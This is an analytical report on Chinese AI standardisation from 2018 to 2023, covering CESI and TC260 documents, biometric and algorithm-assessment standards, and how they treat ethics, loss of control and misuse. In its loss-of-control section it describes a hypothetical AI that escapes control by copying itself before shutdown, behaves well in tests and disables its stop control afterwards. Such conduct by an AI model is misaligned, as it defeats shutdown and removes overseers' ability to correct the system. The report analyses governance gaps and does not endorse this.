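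AI standards in general were to come first, by 2023, in manufacturing, transport, finance, security, homes, elder care, environmental protection, education, healthcare and justice. "Security" here is *anfang* (安防), the guarding of buildings and public places, often with cameras. Standards for security cameras and courtrooms were therefore urgent, but neither field was a named priority for ethics. TC260's 2021 guide made a different selection, and its rule on sole reliance also covers finance and education.

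### CESI's white paper of July 2021

CESI compiled the second edition of its AI white paper a year after the Guidelines. It lists 57 contributing institutions, up from about thirty in 2018. They include Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese arms of Microsoft and IBM. Several of China's main suppliers of facial recognition and video surveillance also contributed, among them SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua. Renmin University, where Guo Rui taught law, contributed in 2018 but is not on the new list.

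The paper's own discussion of ethics consists of two points under the heading "AI ethics challenges": people's understanding of the moral hazards of AI products lags behind, and the products "lack robust ethical controls" while gaining more power to decide for themselves. CESI expected this to cause more ethical problems but did not name any or suggest a remedy.

Security got slightly more attention. CESI warned that criminals could abuse data and called for safe, reliable and controllable development. It also said that algorithms perform poorly in environments unlike those they were trained in and are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

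Trustworthiness appears mainly in the survey of international work. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, had a working group on trustworthiness, which had ten of the subcommittee's 31 projects. The group had published an overview of trustworthiness and an introduction to testing the robustness of neural networks. It was still working on bias, explainability, risk management, functional safety and ethical concerns.

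CESI's paragraph on TC260 mentions only standards for biometrics, such as fingerprint recognition. Surprisingly, it omits both TC260's 2019 white paper on AI security and the practice guide issued six months earlier. CESI housed the committee's secretariat and had helped to write the white paper, so it must have known about both documents. Perhaps the paragraph was meant to cover only formal standards. Even so, a reader who relied on the 2021 paper would have missed most of what Chinese standards bodies had written on AI security and ethics.

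#### Problems that CESI admitted

CESI was frank about technical gaps. Chips from different makers used different instruction sets and had no uniform standards, so software written for one might not run on another. Chinese developers depended on foreign deep learning frameworks. Existing AI tests overlapped and left things out, and China did not yet have a system of testing standards. The lack of testing standards directly affects safety, because a buyer cannot check a claim of robustness without an agreed test.

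The plan also stated that the need for standards could change suddenly as the technology and the market developed, and proposed updating the standards system regularly. It described the system as "only for guiding and supporting industrial development purposes". For robots, connected vehicles and smart manufacturing, it referred to existing plans to avoid contradictions.

#### The ten standards for the near future

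CESI named ten standards to write, test and try out soon. Half concern computing resources or making models run efficiently on different equipment. Others cover data labelling, machine learning systems and the maturity of AI services. Two belong to block H, one on privacy-protecting machine learning and the other on risk assessment.

The risk assessment standard is the most important of the ten for ethics. It was to define risk levels for AI products and a method for assigning products to them, for use by developers, users and outside assessors. CESI's diagram divides AI risk into technology, management and application risk, then breaks these into smaller elements, including robustness, bias, transparency, controllability, privacy, the right to know, accountability, independent auditing and the management of ethical risk.

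The model would have made the 2018 principles much easier to apply. An assessor could check for an audit or a record of accountability more easily than for "human interests". But the paper gives no weights for the elements. If a hospital system scores well on 19 elements and badly on bias, its average may still look excellent, so the assessor needs a rule for whether a bad score on bias alone is enough to fail the system.

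### Counting the ethics and security standards

An appendix lists the 215 standards that CESI counted as part of the system. The table sorts them by block and status. "In progress" covers the standards listed as "under study" and one listed as "in review", and "planned" means "to be developed".

| Block | Published | In progress | Planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Basic standards | 11 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
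| B. Supporting technology | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C. Software and hardware | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| D. General technologies | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| E. Particular fields | 45 | 12 | 3 | 60 |
| F. Products and services | 26 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| G. Industry applications | 46 | 10 | 2 | 58 |
| H. Security and ethics | 24 | 8 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 162 | 43 | 10 | 215 |

Five standards appear twice, so the list really contains 210. None of the duplicates is in block H.

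Block H makes up 15 percent of the entries, but 32 of its 33 standards concern security and privacy. The only one under ethics is the risk assessment model, which makes up less than half a percent of all entries. It was an association standard still under study.

Most of the 24 published security standards cover ordinary information security, such as smart cards, radio tags, phone software and factory firewalls, so the figure overstates progress on AI security. A factory firewall may protect an AI system behind it, but it would protect any other software in the same way. Only two titles in block H, the risk assessment model and the standard on machine learning and privacy, mention AI, and neither standard had been published.

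The other blocks have the same problem. The list includes standards for weeding robots, bus terminals and smart mines, some of which have little to do with machine learning. A fairer comparison counts only titles that mention AI. After removing a duplicate, there are 33 of these, and two (6 percent) are in block H.

A more generous count adds standards from other blocks. Three cover robot safety, one covers the protection of children who use phones and similar devices, one covers traffic data security and one covers attacks on biometric systems. Two planned standards cover the trustworthiness and reliability of computer vision. These bring the total to 41, or 19 percent, but none of them addresses fairness or responsibility by name. CESI also left at least one relevant document out of the 215, a published AI standard on visual privacy that appears in its separate table of association standards.

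### What changed between the 2018 and 2021 editions

The discussion of unforeseen behaviour and human interests shrank from more than three pages to a few lines, and part of it was reworded in technical terms. CESI had earlier warned of decisions that "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity" (*Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'*, translated by Ding, 2018). The closest passage in 2021 is about "weak generalizability", the loss of performance in unfamiliar surroundings.

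This is more precise but covers less. An engineer can measure how far a model's accuracy falls when it moves from one hospital to another, but a system may stay accurate and still have effects that nobody expected. For example, a route planner might correctly find the fastest road for every driver and fill a quiet street with lorries.

The main text of the 2021 edition does not include the principle of human interests. In 2018 CESI wrote that "the ultimate goal of AI should be to benefit human welfare", and explained the duties that followed from this principle. The closest equivalents in 2021 are fairness, "goodness" and the right to know, which appear without definitions as boxes in the risk assessment diagram.

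In 2018 CESI wanted transparency mainly for prediction and liability. The 2021 paper refers instead to explainability, which it lists as a feature of the ISO and IEC life cycle model. It describes American principles for explainability but no longer gives CESI's own reason for wanting it. The life cycle model does improve on the 2018 safety argument, which relied on good goals at the start, because it includes monitoring and re-evaluation after a system goes into use.

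The 2018 warning about officials who misuse personal data also disappeared. The first case study in 2021 describes a city management system from YITU, one of the contributing companies, that analyses 650 video streams. Its nearly 300 algorithms can detect crowds and loitering, among other things, and build "knowledge graphs of people", which link the system's information about individuals. YITU reports ideal results. It does not discuss consent or limits on official use, though the system's diagram has a column labelled "safety assurance".

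In 2018, CESI listed the lag of ethics and safety standards behind technology as one of the problems facing standardisation. In 2021, it listed overcoming this lag as one of the benefits of standardisation, although the appendix contained one unfinished ethics standard.

The 2021 paper, a guide to which standards would come next, closes with five recommendations: better coordination, key technical and industry standards, pilot projects, market dominance and more international influence. None is about ethics or security. CESI had not necessarily rejected its earlier views, though. It presented the new edition as building on the old one, and other documents had taken up ethics in the meantime.

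### Why an industrial plan might put ethics last

Makers of chips and software gain directly from common interfaces. If five deep learning frameworks must run on eight kinds of chip, engineers may have to write 40 adapters, one for each pair. A shared interface reduces that to 13, one for each framework and each chip. Every company saves money, so volunteers for the committee are fairly easy to find. A fairness standard, by contrast, may cost each company money while most of the benefit goes to people who never bought its product.

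The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford University, described some systems and practices as "transaction-distant", meaning far removed from the deal between buyer and seller, and thought that setting standards for them would need a concerted effort by AI researchers and outsiders. CESI's project had few outsiders, since its contributors were mostly companies, along with research institutes and universities.

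It also matters which ministry oversees standards. The European technology policy think tank interface says economics ministries have traditionally handled standardisation. It advises foreign ministries to help civil society groups take part in AI standards, especially on ethics. CESI reports to the industry ministry, whose goals were to develop products. SESEC's *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021) lists the ministry's priorities for 2018–2020, which included connected cars, service robots, drones, medical image analysis and translation.

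Product tests are also easier to agree on. Two laboratories can run the same program on a server and compare the times, but they can't use a test to settle whether a lender should aim for equal approval rates or equal error rates between groups, because that is a choice between values.

Still, there is a good case for starting with the basics. A rule against bias is hard to enforce if one company uses "bias" to mean any statistical error and another uses it to mean unfair treatment. An auditor tracing a bad decision also needs records of how people labelled the data and a shared description of the system's parts. On this view, standards for terminology, data labelling and testing are early work on ethics. CESI's rule was to "lead with basics", although it also wanted to start with whatever was most mature and most useful to industry.

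ISO and IEC's work gives some support to the argument that ethics standards need foundations, but it also shows that some of these foundations already existed, so committees did not have to wait for a complete set of AI standards. Their AI risk management project adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on managing risk. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* similarly considers how ethical guidelines for AI could build on ISO's standard on social responsibility.

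The argument for starting with basics also explains only part of CESI's list. A standard on data labelling may well help an auditor find bias, but one on sharing computing power between users does little for fairness. The argument doesn't explain why even the standards in progress or planned included only one on ethics. Listing a project takes little work, and the Guidelines had called for preparatory research on ethics by 2021. CESI could have listed a standard on human review of medical decisions, for example, and left the drafting until the terminology was ready.

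## Which formal standards had appeared by 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, TC260 published eight national standards that it later counted as directly related to AI. Seven concern biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, and the eighth concerns data from vehicles. In 2019 the committee had admitted that China had no official security standard for AI itself, and the country still had none at the end of 2022.

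An appendix to the second white paper on AI security, which TC260 published in May 2023, has two lists of Chinese standards. The first, headed "AI security standards", has four entries, of which only one, an association standard on risk management, had been published. The second has 29 entries for security standards "directly related to AI", of which 20 had been published. Seventeen of those 20 deal with biometrics, and the other three are a vehicle standard and two association standards on visual privacy.

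### Faces, voices, genes and cars

These are TC260's eight standards, all of them recommended and not mandatory.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| GB/T 38542-2020 | Framework for biometric identity checks on mobile devices |
| GB/T 38671-2020 | Technical requirements for remote face recognition systems |
| GB/T 40660-2021 | Basic requirements for protecting biometric information |
| GB/T 41773-2022 | Security of gait recognition data |
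| GB/T 41806-2022 | Security of gene recognition data |
| GB/T 41807-2022 | Security of voiceprint data |
| GB/T 41819-2022 | Security of face recognition data |
| GB/T 41871-2022 | Security of data processing in vehicles |

The two standards from 2020 cover systems that check people's identities, and the later ones cover the data. For example, when a customer opens a bank account by scanning her face with her phone, the standard on remote face recognition covers the system that compares her face with a stored picture, while the standard on face data covers the images and measurements the bank then holds.

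In 2022, TC28's biometrics subcommittee published two parts of a standard on presentation attacks, in which someone shows a sensor a photograph, mask or recording instead of a real person. It published a third part in 2023. The China Communications Standards Association published a standard on face recognition in mobile devices in 2022, and Shanghai's market regulator was drafting one that would classify uses of face recognition.

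Data standards can prevent leaks and unnecessary collection, but a company may protect its face data perfectly and still run a system that misidentifies one ethnic group far more often than another.

### Why personal data came first

TC260 gave no reason for this order. The simplest explanation is that much of the work was already under way. The committee had issued a standard on iris recognition in 2007, and its 2019 white paper lists projects on network face recognition and on protecting biometric information, which probably became GB/T 38671 and GB/T 40660. Its big data working group, set up in 2016, had also issued six national standards on data security and personal information by 2019. The committee therefore already had experts, agreed terms and unfinished drafts in these areas, while for AI in general it had a research project.

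New laws gave the later standards a clearer purpose. China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law both took effect in the second half of 2021, and drafting teams can turn legal duties into instructions fairly directly. The vehicle standard, for example, supports a set of trial rules on car data. The 2020 standards came before both laws, so they cannot be attributed to them.

Personal data is also easier to inspect than most properties of a model. If a customer closes her account, an inspector can check whether her face data is still in the company's database. But in 2023 TC260 wrote that there was still no shared view of how to judge whether an AI system was explainable, which made a uniform test hard to set. It was similarly pessimistic about reliability, because nobody can list every abnormal situation a self-driving car might meet.

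Complaints about face recognition were also easy to understand. TC260 mentions property managers who forced residents to use it at the gates of their housing estates. In such cases, the victim, the company and the data are all known.

The four standards on faces, voices, genes and gait give little help with protecting other confidential information, such as a contract pasted into a chatbot. This gap became obvious once people began using chatbots. In 2023, TC260 warned that employees were typing trade secrets into interactive AI and that developers commonly trained models on what users entered. It put the protection of user input on its list of standards still to be written.

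### The standard for assessing machine learning algorithms

Work on TC260's first general standard on AI security began in 2021. Shangguan, Hu and colleagues (2021) completed the draft for comment, *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*, on 27 July. The committee took comments from 4 August to 2 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*. In May 2023 the text was a draft for approval, and TC260 described it as China's first national standard on AI security and said it would appear soon.

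The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and SAC issued *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* as GB/T 42888-2023 on 6 August 2023, with effect from 1 March 2024. It appeared seven months after the end of 2022 and just over two years after the draft for comment.

CESA had already issued a standard in 2018 for evaluating the reliability of deep learning algorithms, with checks at four stages from requirements to operation. The People's Bank of China (2021), the central bank, issued its *Evaluation specification of artificial intelligence algorithm in financial application* on 26 March 2021, and it took effect the same day. It is an industry standard, which applies to one sector, and TC260's appendix does not include it. The central bank probably had an easier task, because it supervises the sector and did not need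 a text that would also suit a video app or a car maker.

#### Who and what it covers

The standard addresses "algorithm providers", meaning organisations that use machine learning algorithms to perform particular functions. These include developers of the technology and companies that offer services with it. Regulators can also use the standard as a reference for assessments.

The document divides the life of an algorithm into five stages: design and development, verification and validation, deployment and running, maintenance and upgrade, and retirement and decommissioning. The attacks TC260 described in 2019 occur at different stages, with poisoning mostly happening during development and model stealing after launch. An upgrade can fix one mistake but bring back an older one. A company that closes a service may keep a copy of the model, from which someone could recover personal data.

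The standard also sorts its requirements into levels, in line with TC260's 2019 principle of classification.

#### From a principle to a test

The standard opens with security principles, then sets requirements and gives methods for assessing them. A separate chapter covers the assessment process, from preparation and planning to the final report. Based on the page numbers in another English version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2023), the requirements for algorithm technology fill about three pages and the assessment methods about four.

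A hypothetical example shows why the methods take up so much space. Suppose a company sells a program that reads road signs for delivery vans. The principle is that the program should keep working despite interference. The requirement might be that slight changes to the images must not reduce the number of correct answers by more than 10 percent.

To apply the rule, an assessor picks 1,000 pictures of signs and a method of altering them. The program reads 960 of the original pictures correctly and 816 of the altered ones. The drop of 144 is 15 percent of 960, so the program fails.

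However, the result depends on how strongly the assessor alters the pictures. With weaker changes, the program might read 890 correctly, a loss of about 7 percent, and pass. The company would prefer this weaker test to the stronger one that the van drivers would probably want. If a standard sets the 10 percent limit but not the strength of the changes, it leaves much of the decision to the assessor, whom the company may be paying.

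#### Recommendation services and misuse

Two annexes on "algorithmic recommendation services" take up 15 of the standard's 28 pages, excluding the bibliography. One sets requirements and the other gives assessment methods. Both are normative, meaning that compliance with the standard includes complying with them. The term "algorithmic recommendation services" covers personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and programs that make scheduling decisions, such as which driver gets which order, as well as programs that generate text, pictures or voices.

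This classification matches a regulation that the CAC and three other government bodies issued on 31 December 2021 and that took effect on 1 March 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) note in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* that under an earlier draft, the CAC alone would have administered the regulation.

The draft standard was ready for comment five months before the regulation came out. CSET described that draft as security guidelines for developers, with procedures for assessing how vulnerable algorithms are to cyberattacks. By 2023, more than half the standard concerned the services that the new regulation covers. The drafting group had also grown from 18 organisations to 34, adding Beijing Xiaoju, the company behind the ride-hailing app Didi, which depends on scheduling algorithms. The regulation seems to have shifted the standard's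 focus somewhat from cybersecurity towards the treatment of users.

The standard is also most likely to affect misuse through its annexes. TC260 explains the regulation and its companion on synthetic media as a response to the spread of illegal and "bad" information, infringement of users' rights and manipulation of public opinion. A requirement for recommendation services could address all of these when the provider is responsible or could have prevented them. It would do less to stop a fraudster who clones a voice with somebody else's program, because the assessment covers the provider.

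The standard's link with loss of control is weaker. Its scope and definitions cover security, providers and the stages of an algorithm's life, but do not mention people's ability to overrule a running system. The decommissioning stage is the closest, because an assessor could ask whether a provider can withdraw an algorithm completely. But planned retirement is much easier than an emergency stop. A company might need three months to replace the program that assigns its drivers, but have only ten minutes to respond to a dangerous fault.

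T/ISC 0091-2025, a later association standard on how internet platforms should manage recommendation algorithms, lists GB/T 42888 as a normative reference. A platform that claims to follow the association standard must also follow whatever parts of GB/T 42888 that standard cites.

Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, nevertheless considers TC260's February 2024 security requirements for generative AI services the first document from a national body to set out the substance of an algorithm security assessment. This is hard to reconcile with GB/T 42888, a national standard issued six months earlier, although that standard did not take effect until March 2024. Jia may have given the February document more weight because it implemented a regulation that already required some generative AI services to undergo assessment.

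### Risk management and terminology

Of the four "AI security standards", only T/CESA 1193-2022, on assessing the ability to manage AI risk, had been published. It probably came out of the risk assessment project that CESI had named among its ten priorities in 2021.

If so, the subject changed. CESI had planned to rate products, but the title of the 2022 standard refers to *capability* (能力), which belongs to an organisation. A hospital with trained staff, good records and a careful approval procedure, for example, may score well for capability and still buy a diagnostic program that misses one tumour in five. Good procedures should help the hospital discover this, but a patient would want to know about the program itself.

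T/CFEII 0019-2024, a later association standard on secure and trustworthy AI, adapts the earlier standard's definitions of "algorithm" and "model". An algorithm is a clearly defined, finite and ordered set of rules for solving problems such as classification, reasoning or prediction. A model is a computing structure that results from training with an algorithm and produces inferences or predictions from input data.

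The difference between an algorithm and a trained model matters for any assessment. Two banks could use the same algorithm to predict who will repay a loan, with one training it on accurate records and the other on records that a criminal has altered. Only the second model would be dangerous, but an inspector who took "algorithm security" literally and examined only the algorithm would pass both. GB/T 42888 reduces this risk by covering the algorithm's validation and use, when there is a trained model to test.

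The national terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, came from the general AI committees and does not appear in TC260's lists of security standards. The same 2024 document quotes its definition of artificial intelligence as the discipline of researching and developing the mechanisms and applications of AI systems. Drafters can't use this definition to decide whether a particular product counts as AI. For that, they need a definition of an AI system, which the 2024 document gives as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined goals.

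The shared vocabulary did not extend to the properties that matter most for safety. TC260 wrote in May 2023 that documents still defined reliability, explainability and fairness differently, and that standards should unify the definitions and the ways of measuring these properties. Controllability was one of TC260's eight security attributes in 2019 but has no entry of its own in the 2023 list. It appears there under transparency, which is defined as requiring an AI system to remain "controllable" (可控) during design, training, testing and deployment.

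### Results against the plans

In 2019, TC260 proposed seven early projects. The table pairs each with the closest work in the May 2023 white paper, though some matches are loose.

| Early project of 2019 | Closest work in May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Security reference framework | Framework for AI computing platforms only, out for comment |
| Data set security | Shanghai local standard, out for comment; TC260 also wanted one on training data for generative AI |
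| Data labelling security | TC260 wanted a standard on labelling for generative AI |
| Trustworthy machine learning models | GB/T 42888, awaiting publication |
| Open source framework security | Industry standard on AI development platforms, approved as a project |
| Guide to the secure use of AI | None listed |
| Requirements for AI security service providers | None listed |

None of the seven projects had led to a published national standard after three and a half years, a poor result by TC260's own measure, since it had chosen them for their urgency. Data sets and labelling were urgent needs again, now because of generative AI. The plan from the Standardization Administration of China (2020) set an easier target, a first version of the system by 2023, and GB/T 42888 was published in time to count towards it.

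International bodies had also made little progress on AI security standards, and China was slightly ahead. TC260's list of foreign work shows that ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, was only an approved project in May 2023, as was the ISO and IEC standard on AI and privacy. ISO and IEC had moved faster on risk management, where they had a full international standard, ISO/IEC 23894:2023, while China had T/CESA 1193 from an industry association.

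Ethics standards had made the least progress. None of the 33 Chinese entries in TC260's appendix has "ethics" or "fairness" in its title. Work had started elsewhere. SESEC's undated notice *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group* lists guidelines for "ethics and social relations" among the group's ongoing standards, along with a research report on the fairness and supervision of algorithms.

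## How far the documents dealt with loss of control and misuse

CESI and TC260 used words such as "controllable", "abuse" and "misuse" for several different dangers, so counting the words would reveal little about how well they dealt with each one. It is better to compare the documents by whether they name a risk, define it, give somebody a duty to deal with it, and let an outsider check that the person has done so. These steps get progressively harder, from naming a risk, which takes one sentence, to making a duty checkable, which requires the drafters to decide what counts as failure.

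### Three meanings of loss of control

Researchers at CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of AI loss of control when they compiled *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). From the ordinary Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), they derived two senses. Either a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Comparing the documents requires one more distinction, because people may lose that ability either through poor design or because the system works against them. For a delivery robot and a much more capable system, the possibilities are:

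- **Unpredictability.** The robot meets a situation that nobody tested and drives into a pond. Its operator could have stopped it but saw no reason to watch.
- **No means of intervention.** The operator sees the robot heading for the pond, but it has no remote stop, or the signal arrives too late.
- **Escape.** The more capable system acts to prevent people from stopping it, for example by copying itself to another computer before they switch it off.

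Better testing helps with unpredictable behavior, and a stop control with a trained person beside it helps people intervene. Neither is enough for a system that could escape human control, because it might behave well during the tests and disable the stop control afterwards.

The table shows which meaning dominates in each document. It leaves out the General Working Group's 2019 report on ethical risks because TC260's short summary of that report covers neither loss of control nor misuse.

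| Document | Main meaning | Names it? | Defines it? | Gives someone a duty? | Allows a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESI white paper, 2018 | Unpredictability | Yes | No | Proposed for future law | No |
| TC260 white paper, 2019 | Unpredictability | Yes | Partly | In general terms | Tests planned |
| SAC Guidelines, 2020 | None | No | No | No | No |
| The 2021 guide | No means of intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
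| CESI white paper, 2021 | Unpredictability | Partly | No | No | Assessment planned |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. CESI warned in 2018 that automatic decisions might have unforeseen consequences "for humanity". This is a warning about unpredictability, even if the consequences could be very large, because the next sentence in Ding's translation concerns designers and manufacturers who cannot accurately predict the risks of their own products. However, the phrase "for humanity" could suggest escape.

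TC260's 2019 paper gets "partly" for its definition because it limits controllability to preventing abuse. It may leave out escape because TC260 concluded in the opening chapter that deep learning was no solution for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as self-aware AI that can reach the human level. Anyone who believed this had little reason to write a security standard against escape. The same chapter lists reliability and robustness, along with energy consumption, among the bottlenecks that kept AI from being "easy to use", so the working group saw unreliability as a commercial obstacle as well as a danger.

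The "no" for the 2020 Guidelines is perhaps the harshest entry. The Standardization Administration of China planned standards on trustworthy models and on the safe use of service robots. A robot standard could well require an emergency stop, but the plan leaves that choice to later drafters.

The best evidence of how the 2021 guide defined loss of control comes from Shen and Liu's *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, which lists the five risks in TC260's draft of November 2020. The draft describes "out-of-control risk" as going beyond what the developer, designer and deployer have predetermined, understood and can control. CCID used the same five categories in 2025 but defined loss of control by what "humans" can control. The difference matters if a hacker takes over a hospital robot. The draft's wording fits this case because the hospital, as deployer, has lost control of the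 robot. Under CCID's wording, one could argue that control has not been lost because the hacker is human.

The draft's definition is broad enough to include escape, but it does not distinguish a system that resists its operators from one with a jammed switch. A clause on self-copying AI would show that TC260 had considered escape, but neither SESEC nor Freshfields mentions one.

The guide's duty is clearer than its definition. According to Freshfields, the guide calls for fail-safe mechanisms, including manual intervention. An inspector can test whether the stop button stops the robot, but not whether the operator would notice a problem in time, so the table has "partly" in the last column.

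CESI's 2021 white paper included controllability in a planned risk assessment model but did not define the term. This report would have rated the paper much higher if CESI had finished the model and set a pass mark for controllability.

### Human control in the texts the drafters knew

Several foreign texts that TC260's working group summarised already contained a stronger idea of human control. Comparing the summaries with the originals shows what the group borrowed and what it left out.

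#### The Asilomar principles

TC260 ranked the Asilomar principles and IEEE's ethics standards as the world's most influential work on AI ethics. The *Asilomar AI Principles* of 2017 contain five short statements on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. TC260 listed only the thirteen on ethics and values, which include human control and value alignment (designing AI so that its goals and behaviour match human values).

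TC260's list omits all five of Asilomar's longer-term principles. One calls for strict safety and control measures for AI that can improve or copy itself, and another calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks. These principles deal most directly with AI escaping human control. TC260 introduced its list as ethics and value principles, so the drafters may have copied only that group. But a reader who knew of Asilomar only from the white paper would not have learned that the conference discussed self-improving AI.

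In English, the first of the principles contrasts beneficial intelligence with "undirected intelligence", which probably means intelligence built without a purpose. A Chinese version instead refers to intelligence that is not under human control, with "human" in brackets. Readers of the two versions could reasonably disagree about whether the principle is a warning about loss of control.

#### The European guidelines

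The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, six months before TC260's white paper. Six of the guidelines' seven requirements have a fairly close match in TC260's paper.

| European requirement | Nearest idea in TC260's 2019 paper |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Controllability, though mainly to prevent abuse |
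| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness, including diverse design teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Human orientation, without the environment |
| Accountability | Parity of authority and responsibility |

TC260 and the European group match least closely on human oversight. The European group wanted people to be able to supervise and override a system, and its checklist included a question about whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. TC260 instead asked for records, tests and predictability, which help people understand a system but do not give them a way to stop it.

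TC260 also reported that European data law gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to intervene in them, give their opinion and reject the result. It presented this as a challenge for AI companies and did not include it among its own attributes. The 2021 guide came much closer to the European position, with its manual controls and its rule against relying on AI alone in sensitive fields.

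#### ISO/IEC TR 24028 and the American monitor

TC260 worked from a draft of ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report on trustworthiness in AI. According to TC260, the draft treats transparency, verifiability, explicability and controllability as four ways to make a system trustworthy. TC260 kept all four terms but made verifiability part of controllability, which moved the meaning of controllability further towards testing. The version that ISO and IEC published in 2020 discusses "human-in-the-loop control points", where an operator can step in, but TC260's definition does not mention an operator.

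TC260 also summarised an American proposal for a two-layer architecture, in which a separate monitor watches the AI that does the work. This is the closest thing in the survey to a technical defence against a system that misbehaves after passing its tests, although the monitor may miss the same things as the system it watches. The architecture would be a natural subject for a standard, but none of the six families of standards TC260 proposed includes it.

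#### Chinese work outside the standards bodies

CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry as CESI, published its AI security white paper in 2018. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) shows that CAICT recommended making AI more consistent with human values and avoiding an AI arms race between countries. Both ideas resemble the Asilomar principles, which CAICT mentions. TC260 included neither in its seven recommendations a year later, although it covered many of the other topics CAICT had, including unemployment, military AI and the manipulation of opinion.

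Despite its interest in values, CAICT in 2018 wanted international research to promote a move from specialised towards general intelligence. In July 2021 its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, written with a research arm of the retailer JD.com, recommended caution in research on AGI. The second white paper from CESI, an institute under the same ministry, came out that month and has no such recommendation.

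Two months later, an expert committee on AI governance issued ethical norms that would give people the right to halt an AI system at any time and keep AI under human control. CSET's translators note in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the norms have no means of enforcement and no punishments. On the four questions, the norms would therefore do well on duty and badly on checking, much like the 2021 guide.

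Chinese academics also wrote about escape. In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, treated strong AI as the major AI risk of the future and discussed the forms it might take. Wang thought existing methods of governance would largely fail to contain AI's growing risks, partly because ethical constraints and self-regulation by companies would not work. If Wang is right, adding the missing definition to the standards documents would not be enough, since nearly everything in them depends on companies choosing to follow advice.

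The drafters borrowed most of the foreign vocabulary but left out the parts about advanced AI and, until 2021, the parts about the operator. Their main addition was to make loss of control a named category of risk, alongside discrimination and unclear responsibility, whereas Asilomar and the European group had written principles and requirements. This was a modest but useful change because it gives a company's risk manager a specific item to assess.

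### Four kinds of misuse

The word "misuse" also covers very different behaviour. Cloning a voice to steal money is a crime. A state that profiles citizens or builds an autonomous weapon acts deliberately and usually within its own laws. A clerk who uses a program for a job it was not built for is careless, and a doctor who stops checking a good program's answers relies on it too much. Police may catch criminals and training may help careless or over-reliant users, but neither will change what states do.

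| Document | Kinds of misuse | Names it? | Defines it? | Gives someone a duty? | Allows a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESI white paper, 2018 | State use; abuse in general | Yes | No | Proposed: government to alert society | No |
| TC260 white paper, 2019 | All four | Yes | Yes | No | Planned for a few tools |
| SAC Guidelines, 2020 | None | No | No | No | No |
| The 2021 guide | Careless use and over-reliance | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
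| CESI white paper, 2021 | Crime | Yes | No | No | No |

#### Crime

TC260's 2019 paper has by far the most material on crime, including real cases of voice fraud and broken CAPTCHAs. It describes what criminals do but gives nobody a definite duty to respond. The closest it comes is a principle on responsibility, under which designers and operators should reduce negative effects and provide remedies. But it doesn't specify whether a developer who discovers that a gang is using her voice program should close the gang's account, warn the victims or call the police.

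The same white paper includes a summary of 2016 draft guidelines from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which deal with these risks better. The guidelines start from the idea that AI can become harmful whether or not anybody intends it. They make researchers responsible for repairing harm they cause by accident and for taking preventive measures when they find malicious use. TC260 reported these guidelines but did not adopt them.

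#### State and military use

CESI's 2018 warning about officials who misuse personal data is the only direct criticism of domestic state use in any of these documents. In a passage on intelligence work, TC260 wrote that analysts can use AI to gather more data from surveillance and social media and to find sensitive facts in it. It warned that this could lead to leaks of important state data, but did not mention the people whose posts the analysts read.

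CAICT also counted some state uses of AI as part of AI security. In DigiChina's excerpts, the "security applications" of AI include censoring harmful content and monitoring public opinion online. TC260 left these applications out because it limited its paper to the security of AI itself. It did warn that malicious actors could use AI to tailor political messages, which involves much of the same technology as the government opinion monitoring that CAICT treated as protection.

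TC260 used strong language about weapons but proposed no duty or standard. CAICT similarly listed military AI among the risks to national security. Its call to avoid an arms race at least gives governments a course of action, though compliance would be very hard to check.

#### Careless use and over-reliance

TC260 took the terms "misuse" (relying on AI too much) and "disuse" (relying on it too little) from the ISO draft, but they are older than that. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used nearly the same terms in a 1997 paper on how people work with automation such as autopilots. They were writing about pilots and operators trying to do a good job, so their scheme doesn't cover criminals. TC260 combined it with the cybersecurity idea of a malicious attacker, which helps explain why the two halves of its account of abuse don't fit together very well.

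The 2021 guide defines its terms less clearly but is stronger on duties. Shen and Liu report that the draft described "social risk" as harm to social values and other systemic harm that results from abuse or misuse. This description identifies the kind of damage but defines neither "abuse" nor "misuse". It also seems to require damage on a large scale, so a single case of voice fraud would fit better under infringement, which in the draft includes damage to property.

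The "yes" for duty rests mainly on the rule against using AI as the sole basis for decisions in fields such as finance and health. This rule concerns over-reliance by organisations, although Freshfields does not use the term. An inspector could check 500 refused loan applications for any evidence besides the AI's score. If there is none, the bank has ignored the advice. If every file has a signature and the same one-line comment, she will suspect that staff approved whatever the program suggested, but will find this hard to prove.

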